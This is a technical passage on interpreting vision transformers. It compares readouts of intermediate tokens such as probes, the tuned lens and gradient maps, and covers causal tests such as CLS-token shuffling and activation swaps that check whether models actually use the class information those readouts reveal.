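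Some of the missing accuracy may be due to class information that the intermediate tokens don't contain. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared large ViTs pretrained on ImageNet with large ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M, a much larger image collection. Probes on the middle layers were up to about 30 percentage points more accurate with JFT-300M. This fits the earlier suggestion that DeiT's smaller training dataset helps explain why its early readouts are worse than those of the ViT-B/16 in *Lab Note*.

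Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, wanted to combine a ViT-B/16's final prediction with predictions from its earlier blocks. They too found that the intermediate CLS tokens didn't separate the classes well enough. The patch tokens did contain useful information, so they trained a four-layer MLP on the patch tokens of each block.

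There were two tasks, each with two classes: detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The table compares the model's ordinary prediction with a majority vote that adds the MLPs of the first five blocks:

| Task | Final classifier alone | Vote with the first five blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 96.38% | 94.64% |
| Retina photographs | 97.64% | 85.62% |

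Five of the six votes come from early blocks, so their patch tokens must contain enough information to classify most of these images. But a four-layer MLP that receives all the patch tokens can do a lot of the classification itself. A linear probe would be a stricter test of what the tokens already encode.

### When a probe does worse than the class head

In the same 2021 comparison with convolutional networks, the researchers also trained probes on single tokens of two ViT-B/32 models, using ten images per class. One model classifies from the CLS token and the other averages its patch tokens. In the last layer, probes on single patch tokens reached roughly 6 to 10% accuracy in the CLS model and 57 to 58% in the average-pooling model. The researchers' explanation is that patch tokens in the CLS model still mainly represent their own part of the image, which makes it hard to classify the whole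 image from one of them.

This is hard to reconcile with Vilas and colleagues' finding, also in a ViT-B/32 that classifies from the CLS token, that the class head ranked the correct class first for 60.73% of patches. A fixed linear classifier couldn't reach 60% unless the patch tokens contained class information.

The two models were trained differently, which may explain much of the difference. The probes used pretrained networks, while Vilas and colleagues' model came with a class head for ImageNet, and learning those classes may have changed its patch tokens too. Ten images per class may also be too few, because the patch at a given position might show a zebra's head in one image and only grass in another. Ten were enough for the average-pooling model, but its tokens vary less with position.

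One could test this by training probes on the patch tokens of a single ImageNet classifier with 10, 100 and 1,000 images per class. If the probes match the class head when trained on more images, the low scores came from too little data. Until someone runs this test, the scores of 6 to 10% are weak evidence that patch tokens lack class information.

### The tuned lens

A probe trained on labels can give the right answer for an image that the model gets wrong. This is useful for finding information but less so for following the model's own prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, developed a readout for the second purpose. It keeps the model's output layer and learns only a transformation of the token that goes into it. For a ViT, this would be

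$$\text{lens}_b(x) = \text{head}\!\left(\mathrm{LN}_{\text{final}}(A_b\, x + d_b)\right)$$

where $A_b$ is a 768 × 768 matrix and $d_b$ a vector, both learned separately for each block $b$. Training starts with $A_b$ as the identity matrix, which leaves the token unchanged, and can then rotate or stretch it into the form that the class head expects. The vector $d_b$ stands in for what the later blocks add on average. The ordinary readout leaves this out, which can favour the same wrong classes in every image.

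The training target is the model's own output. If $p_c$ is the final probability of class $c$ and $q_c$ the lens's probability, training minimises the average of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

over many inputs. This is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a model mistakes a husky for a wolf, a labelled probe learns to answer "husky" but a tuned lens learns to answer "wolf". The lens therefore needs no labels and has no incentive to learn more about the classes than the model knows.

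In language models, the tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens. It also has far fewer weights than a new output matrix, because these models choose between 50,000 or more text fragments. With 1,000 image classes, the saving is small:

| Model | Tuned lens, per block | Linear probe, per block |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 590,592 numbers | 769,000 numbers |
| ViT-L | 1,049,600 numbers | 1,025,000 numbers |

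No published study appears to have applied a tuned lens to an image classifier. Training one for the CLS token would be straightforward, but patch tokens have no obvious target. If the target for every patch were the model's final prediction, the lens would learn to predict the main object's class at every patch. Using each patch's own readout after the last block as the target would avoid this, but in most classifiers the training loss does not depend on those final patch tokens.

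*LatentLens* (2026) reports the closest test, which used image tokens inside language models. It trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million tokens from 2,000 images, for four combinations of a language model and a vision network. The share of interpretable tokens rose by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and fell in the other three. In the combination where the logit lens already worked best, the tuned lens helped in early layers but lowered the score by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. An unsuitable target may be part of the reason here too, since language models usually learn to predict text rather than what follows an image token.

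Even a successful tuned lens can be misleading about how the model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, points out that a tuned lens shows what a model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing, and that the learned transformation may hide intermediate steps. If a token encodes only "green" and "near water", the lens may learn to predict "frog" several blocks before the network combines the two features.

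### Using gradients to choose the direction

Another way to correct for the later layers is to measure how changes to the token affect their output. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) does this for image tokens in a language model with a "Jacobian lens". For each word, the lens computes how small changes to an intermediate token would change the word's final score. It averages this gradient over 23 images and uses the average in place of the word's output weights.

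For patch tokens in a classifier, the corresponding direction for class $c$ would be

$$v_{c,b} = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_c}{\partial x_i^b}\right)$$

where the logit is the model's ordinary output from the CLS token. The gradient then includes the attention layers that carry information from the patch to the CLS token, which the class head skips when it reads a patch directly.

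The new direction might correct some inverted maps. In Schaffer and colleagues' small transformer, a negative $\alpha$ makes object patches score low even though their evidence raises the class's final logit. The gradient before the attention layer is positive whatever the sign of $\alpha$, so the new direction would give the object patches higher scores. But in a real network, a patch's effect can differ from image to image, and averaging over images would hide this.

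### Content outside the class list

All the readouts so far are limited to a fixed list of words or classes. ImageNet includes "car wheel", so a class head can label a wheel, but ImageNet has no class for a door handle or the colour blue. The head still ranks some class first for a patch that shows either.

A low score for the correct class can therefore also mean that a layer has detected only parts or properties of the object. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces the features behind CLIP's recognition of a mobile phone:

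| Layer | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| 3 | uniform blue colour |
| 6 | keypad |
| 7 | device with buttons |
| 8 | device that displays the time |
| 9 and 10 | communication device |

In an ImageNet classifier, a feature for devices with buttons might raise the scores for both "remote control" and "dial telephone". One could easily misread this as uncertainty about which object is in the image.

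Probes can learn labels that aren't on the class list, such as colours, materials or parts. The middle layers are often useful for this. In *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues trained a probe that combines all the layers of a ViT, and it consistently beat standard linear probes across 20 datasets. Intermediate layers helped most on tasks that differed from the network's pretraining. But someone has to choose and label each property in advance, and a probe trained for colour won't reveal that the network has an unexpected feature for keypads.

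### Showing internal states as pictures

An image generator doesn't require a list of classes. Generators worked poorly on updates from single attention heads but better on the whole residual stream. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, images generated from the residual stream of a 48-block CLIP model began to resemble the input image around layer 30.

For single heads, the paper introduces the Diffusion Steering Lens. It uses the image generator Kandinsky 2.2, which already takes this CLIP model's output as its input:

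1. The CLIP model processes the real image and an image of random noise.
2. In the noise run, the method replaces the chosen head's output $x^*$ with $x^* + 100\,(x - x^*)$, where $x$ is the head's output for the real image.
3. It keeps all later attention heads and MLP layers at their outputs from the noise run, so they can't respond to the change.
4. The generator turns the final vector into a picture.

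Because the later layers can't respond, the final residual stream equals the one from the noise run plus $100\,(x - x^*)$. The large factor makes the head's contribution outweigh everything else, which probably explains why the pictures were noisy at low factors and stable above 10.

The researchers tested the method in two ways on eight ImageNet images. First, they switched off individual heads and measured how much the CLIP model's output changed. The output tended to change more when the head's picture resembled the input, though this relationship was less clear when the generator received the heads' updates directly. Some heads whose pictures resembled the input had little effect, possibly because later layers compensated for their loss.

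For the second test, the researchers added an object such as a flower to each image and used a vision-language model to find the heads whose pictures showed the object. Switching these heads off moved the output back towards the original image's output. This worked better than switching off the same number of random heads in each layer, and nearly as well as switching off heads chosen directly by their effect on the output.

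These tests suggest that the pictures can identify heads that contribute a visible object, but not every detail in the pictures is necessarily real. The generator can add details that aren't in the head's output, and the strong amplification may change what that output represents. To use this method on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, you would also need a generator trained to accept its tokens.

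### Which readout to use

| Question | Suitable readout | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| When does the class appear in the form that the model outputs? | Class head | Class information in another form |
| Does a token contain class information in any linear form? | Linear probe, compared with the class head | Whether the model uses the information |
| When does the model's own answer, right or wrong, become predictable? | Tuned lens | Whether the network has already worked out the answer |
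| Which direction in a patch token would raise a class's final score? | Jacobian lens | Effects that differ from image to image |
| Does a token encode a particular colour, texture or part? | Probe trained on labels for that property | Properties that nobody thought to label |
| What visible content does an attention head contribute? | Diffusion Steering Lens | Which details come from the head and which from the generator |

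## Testing whether the model uses what the readout shows

A good readout shows that a token contains class information, but the model may not use that information. For example, the class head ranks the correct class first for most patch tokens after the last block of a ViT-B/32, yet these tokens can't affect the prediction.

A token at an earlier depth can affect the output, but only an experiment shows whether it does. The experiment is to change the token, run the remaining blocks and compare the new output with the old one.

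### Why readable evidence may have no effect

Later layers may not use the class information that a readout finds in a patch token. An attention layer processes the token through its own key and value matrices, which may give little weight to the directions that a probe or the class head responds to.

The evidence may also be too weak to change the answer. Suppose the CLS token after block 6 contributes 1 point to the final logit for "zebra", and later blocks add another 10 points from the patch tokens. Replacing this CLS token with one from a photograph of a teapot lowers the "zebra" logit from 11 to 10 and raises the "teapot" logit from 0 to 1. The model still answers "zebra", even though the original token contributed to that answer.

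Finally, several tokens may contain the same evidence, so the others can make up for the loss of one. A test that measures accuracy therefore shows whether the model needs a token's information, but it can miss a smaller influence that would show up in the logits.

### What to put in the token's place

Setting a token to zero is the simplest change, but it can do damage that has nothing to do with the information in the token. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tested this on register tokens. They replaced the four registers after every block and measured how well a linear probe could classify images from the final CLS token:

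| Replacement for the registers | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Average over many images | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

The last two replacements remove the registers' information about each image, as zeroing does, but accuracy hardly changes. The drop in accuracy from zeroing therefore doesn't show that this information is essential. Probes can read the class from individual registers, so this is another case of readable information that the model doesn't need, at least for the tasks in the study.

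Zeros do so much damage because they are unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Suppose one coordinate of a register is always close to 50 and varies by 1 or 2 between images. Swapping in a register from another image changes that coordinate by 1 or 2, while zeroing changes it by about 50. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the largest DINOv2 model. A few very large coordinates dominate that model's register token with the largest norm, which has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images.

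It is therefore better to take the replacement from another image. One can shuffle tokens among all the images in a batch, which gives an average effect, or copy a token between two chosen images, which allows more specific questions. The second method is an activation swap. (The usual name is "activation patching", which has nothing to do with image patches.)

### Shuffling the CLS tokens

*Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used* (*Lab Note*) describes a test on five models. Its author shuffled the CLS tokens at one layer at a time, within random batches of 128 ImageNet images, and measured the accuracy of each model's output.

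In all five models, accuracy held steady until the shuffling reached the last layers, although probes could read much of the class information from earlier CLS tokens. This also affects how to interpret class-head readouts. In the ViT-B/16, the readout at layer 5 ranks the correct class near the top on average, yet the model classifies about as well when the CLS token at that layer comes from a different image.

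The post's author concludes that the networks don't use the information in early CLS tokens. Instead, they seem to build patch tokens that can supply the class to almost any CLS token in the last layers.

Some of these models also use other tokens for their output, which could hide the effect of shuffling. In a distilled DeiT, for example, the distillation head can still give the right answer after the CLS token has lost it. The author therefore switched off the other inputs where possible:

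| Model | Input to the classifier | Control |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, BEiT | CLS token | none needed |
| DeiT with distillation | CLS and distillation tokens | distillation head off |
| DINOv2 | CLS token and average patch token | average patch token off |
| CLIP, as set up in the post | average patch token | not possible |

In every model except CLIP, accuracy fell to chance when the shuffling reached the last layer, in some cases only with the control. This confirms that the shuffling worked. Switching off the distillation head made a difference only in the later layers, while switching off DINOv2's average patch token lowered accuracy by a nearly constant amount at every depth. This constant drop may be because the DINOv2 classifier learned to use both halves of its input and does worse with one.

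The control for DeiT is incomplete because the distillation token can still pass class information to the CLS token through attention. Shuffling both tokens together would prevent this. The CLIP result is weak evidence about how CLIP normally works, since the post's classifier ignores the CLS token, which CLIP uses for its output.

A random shuffle also leaves, on average, one image per batch with its own CLS token. If the model gets 80% of those images right, accuracy can't be expected to fall much below 0.7%, even though chance for 1,000 classes is 0.1%. Giving each image the next image's token avoids this.

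### Sensitivity inside the network

In a follow-up, the same author looked at what shuffling does inside a ViT-B/16, using small images from 200 classes. The author trained a probe on each layer's normal CLS tokens, then shuffled the tokens at one layer and applied the probes to the later layers.

Probe accuracy in the last layers recovered almost completely, even when the shuffling took place just one layer earlier. But shuffling still reduced probe accuracy in the middle layers, even when it took place several layers earlier. Class information therefore builds up in the CLS token from one middle layer to the next.

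This qualifies the first result. Early class information does reach later CLS tokens, but the model can still give the right answer without it, so the information is better described as "not needed" than "not used".

A likely explanation is that a CLS token from another image adds that image's class evidence to the residual stream, so a probe a few layers later receives evidence for two classes. By the end of the network, the updates from the correct image's patches would be large enough to outweigh the wrong evidence.

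A second experiment tested whether the CLS token contains anything that the patches lack. For each of the last four layers of a DINOv2 model, the author learned a distribution of artificial CLS tokens, passed random samples from it through the layer together with the real patch tokens, and trained a small network to read the class from the result. The artificial tokens gave better accuracy than the model's own CLS tokens in the earlier of these layers, but not in the last ones. Keeping the original CLS token next to the artificial one hardly helped, so the patches seem to contain most of the information in the CLS token. These results are preliminary because the author hadn't finished tuning the training.

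### Withholding the CLS token until the last block

Shuffling at block 8 doesn't remove useful information that the CLS token may already have passed to the patches in blocks 1 to 7. Ghiasi and colleagues prevented this transfer in a ViT-B/16 by letting the patches attend only to one another in the first 11 blocks. They added the CLS token just before block 12. They had computed its value by running the network on the CLS token alone, so it was the same for every image.

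| | Ordinary model | CLS token only in block 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 84.20% | 78.61% |
| Top-5 accuracy | 97.16% | 94.18% |

A single block can therefore collect most of the class evidence from the patches. The remaining 5.6 points of top-1 accuracy may depend on evidence that the CLS token normally gathers earlier. But the change also gives every layer slightly unusual inputs, which could lower accuracy by itself.

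Training a network with a late CLS token removes this second problem. In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) trained versions of DeiT-S that differed only in where the CLS token enters. Accuracy was 79.9% when it entered at the input, 80.5% when it entered before the last two blocks and 80.3% when it entered before the last one. The networks trained without an early CLS token therefore lost no accuracy, but an ordinary network may still make some use of it.

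Attention patterns also suggest that patches attend little to the CLS token in late layers. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) measured how central the CLS token is to the attention between tokens, with values that sum to 1 across all tokens. In ViT-B/16, the CLS token's value fell from 0.502 to 0.004 with depth. An equal share for each of the 197 tokens would be 0.005, so by the end the CLS token receives about as much attention as an average patch. But the study didn't change any tokens, and attention weights alone don't show what information moves between tokens.

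The late role of the CLS token may not extend to very large models. Lappe and Giese compared the final CLS token with its earlier states in four sizes of DINOv2. In the three smaller models, the CLS token changed sharply in the last layer. In the giant model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, it changed gradually and was already very similar to its final state one layer before the end. Shuffling would probably start to affect this model's output earlier than it did in the base-size models in *Lab Note*.

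*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) also describes the final CLS token as the product of many preceding layers. This need not conflict with the shuffling results, even in a smaller model. An early layer can contribute much to the final vector without determining which class ranks first, or it can contribute evidence the patches would supply again later.

### Activation swaps in a counting model

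Swaps between chosen images can test patch tokens as well as the CLS token. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on a plain background. Each shape fills one patch or a row of three, so no patch is partly covered. The model distinguished counts from 1 to 10 with 100% accuracy on test images.

In the basic experiment, one image contains objects A and B, and the other contains only A. The correct answers are 2 and 1. Huang and Chang copied tokens from one forward pass into the other, one layer at a time, and measured the difference between the logits for "2" and "1". To compare such effects across image pairs, one can put them on a common scale. If $d$ is this difference, then

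$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{after swap}} - d_{\text{receiving image}}}{d_{\text{source image}} - d_{\text{receiving image}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the swap left the output unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it moved the output fully to that of the source image.

In early layers, copying the patches of object B into the image without it changed the answer from 1 to 2, as one would expect from adding an object.

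In middle layers, copying the patch tokens of object A from one image to the other also changed the answer from 1 to 2, although both images contain A in the same place. These tokens must therefore contain information about the rest of the image. The reverse swap changed the answer from 2 to 1.

Copying the CLS token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens. The results hardly match those of the swaps:

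| Token | Probe accuracy above 90% | Swap changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token | from the middle layers | final layers only |
| Patch of an object in both images | final layers only | middle layers only |

In the middle layers, the count can be read from the CLS token, but the token doesn't determine the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information from the patches at this stage, so later layers correct a swapped CLS token. By the final layers, the count can also be read from the object patches, but that information no longer passes to the CLS token.

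The reverse mismatch, in which middle-layer patches affect the answer but probes can barely read the count, is harder to explain. Swaps with more objects suggest that each object's patches contain a rough or partial count, which moves the answer toward the source image's count without fully determining it. When the source image had three objects and the other image had only the three-patch rectangle, copying the rectangle in blocks 8 and 9 raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. With four objects in the source image, copying the rectangle and one square briefly raised the answer from 1 to 3, but no combination of the rectangle and two squares raised it to 4.

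Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 image pairs. The result for the CLS token agrees with *Lab Note*, which used photographs and a different intervention.

The result for patches is less certain to apply to ordinary classifiers. To count objects, the network has to combine information from all of them, whereas a single striped patch can be strong evidence for "zebra". Huang and Chang also used probes trained on only about 750 images instead of the model's own class head. Applying the class head to the same tokens would show whether its readouts follow the swaps more closely.

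### Gradient maps

Vilas and colleagues used the class head in a different way to estimate which patches matter to an ImageNet classifier. They start from the CLS token's readout after block $b$ and compute the loss $\ell^b$ for a chosen class $c$, which is lower when the class has a higher probability. They then calculate how the loss would change if the CLS token gave patch $i$ slightly more attention in that block:

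$$g_i^{b,h} = -\frac{\partial \ell^b}{\partial \alpha_i^{b,h}}$$

Here $\alpha_i^{b,h}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, as before. A positive score means that more attention to the patch would strengthen the class in the CLS token. The scores for one head and block form a map, and summing them over all heads and blocks gives a map for the whole network.

This score is quite different from the patch's own readout. Leaving out the block's MLP layer and the final normalisation, it equals

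$$g_i^{b,h} = \Big(w_c - \sum_k q_k w_k\Big) \cdot W^{b,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(x_i^{b-1})$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$ in the CLS readout. The plain readout multiplies the patch token directly by $w_c$. The gradient score first passes the token through $W^{b,h}$, the matrix that the attention head itself uses to turn the token into an update for the CLS token. It therefore measures what the patch could contribute through attention, even if the class head gives a poor readout of the patch itself.

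If the CLS readout at a block already gives class $c$ a probability near 1, the bracketed expression in the formula is close to zero. The block therefore adds little to the total map, even if its attention contributes a lot to the answer.

### Removing patches in order of importance

To test the total maps, Vilas and colleagues removed patches step by step from a ViT-B/32's input images and measured its accuracy after each step. If a map is right, accuracy should drop little when the least important patches are removed first and quickly when the most important ones are. They compared their maps with those from an established method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), which combines gradients and attention from the whole network.

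| Order of removal | Better if | Gradient maps | Chefer, Gur and Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important first | higher | 83.63% | 84.54% |
| Most important first | lower | 41.28% | 39.29% |

The percentages are areas under the accuracy curve, roughly the average accuracy over all the steps. In both tests, the gradient maps did significantly better than a random order of patch removal but slightly worse than the older method, by 0.9 and 2.0 points. Their advantage over the older method is that one can also draw them for a single block or head.

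Vilas and colleagues could remove up to 60% of the patches, starting with the least important, without lowering accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose. This result may partly depend on the correct labels. The paper's notation suggests that they drew each map for the correct class, which would mean that they first removed the patches that support other classes. For an image that the model had wrongly classified as "ibex", this could remove the evidence for "ibex" and correct the mistake. Drawing the maps for the model's predicted class would avoid this.

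Vilas and colleagues ran the same test with linear probes. They ranked the patches by how well a probe on each patch token identified the correct class, and removed them in that order. As noted earlier, the probe scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered.

The gradient maps use the model's own head instead of a separately trained one, and they also take attention into account. Because the comparison changes both at once, the good results support only the gradient score and don't show that the class head's plain patch readouts would do better. A third ranking, by each patch's class identifiability under the model's own head, would separate the two effects.

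The plain readout will probably fail in some models. In a classifier with inverted maps, such as DeiT-S, first removing the patches that the readout ranks as least important would remove the object.

Removing a patch from the input tests only whether that patch's pixels matter. If the token for a background patch receives evidence for "zebra" from the animal and passes it on to the CLS token, that token may be important at block 10 even though the patch's pixels are not. Testing the token itself requires swapping it at block 10.

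### A swap in a single attention head

In a demonstration of the Prisma library, Joseph made a much smaller intervention. Replacing the CLS token's output from one attention head (head 4 in layer 11) changed a ViT's prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". The head attended to the cat's ears and face and seems to have been pushing the model towards "tabby cat".

A swap in one head can decide the prediction, even though the head produces only 64 of the numbers that make up an attention update. The two classes may already have been close. If "tabby cat" led "Border collie" by 0.5 points and the head contributed 1 point to that lead, removing its contribution would put "Border collie" ahead. This is a single example, and Joseph lists as an open question whether the head has the same effect on other images that contain both cats and dogs.

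### The order in which to run the tests

It makes sense to begin with the CLS token, because one simple test covers every depth. With the tokens of a shuffled batch saved after each block, the procedure is:

```
donor = [2, 3, ..., 128, 1]      # each image gets the next one's CLS token

for b in 1 to 12:
    tokens = copy of saved[b]
    tokens[:, CLS] = saved[b][donor, CLS]
    logits = head(final_norm(run blocks b+1 to 12 on tokens))
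    save how often the top class is that of the original image
    save how often the top class is that of the donor image
    save the average logits of both classes
```

After block 12, the predictions must match the donors' ordinary predictions exactly. If they don't, the code is wrong or the classifier also uses other tokens. The whole loop takes about as much compute as five and a half ordinary forward passes, since each run starts from a saved block.

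Each mixed run combines the donor image's CLS token with the original image's patches, so the results also show the depth at which the patches stop mattering. The prediction switches from the original image's class to the donor's at the depth where the CLS token begins to outweigh the patches. If the prediction matches neither image, the mixture has probably disrupted the network. In models with registers, the test is worth repeating with the donor's registers included, because they can also carry class information.

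The next step is to swap patch tokens between two images at depths before the prediction comes to depend mainly on the CLS token. This works best with images that differ only in the object, such as a zebra and a horse pasted at the same place on the same lawn. One can swap only the object patches, or only the background patches, and measure the effect on the difference between the zebra and horse logits. If the readout from the background patches ranks "zebra" first but swapping those patches has no effect, the model doesn't depend on what their readout shows.

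The next step is to swap individual attention and MLP updates at the depths where swapping whole tokens had an effect. A ViT-B has 144 attention heads, and some will seem important in any one image by chance, so the heads should be chosen on one set of images and tested on another.

Removal tests are necessary only if a map will be used to explain predictions. They should compare the plain readout, the gradient score and a random order, with every map drawn for the class the model predicts. A ranking by distance from the centre of the image is a useful fourth comparison, because the object is often there.
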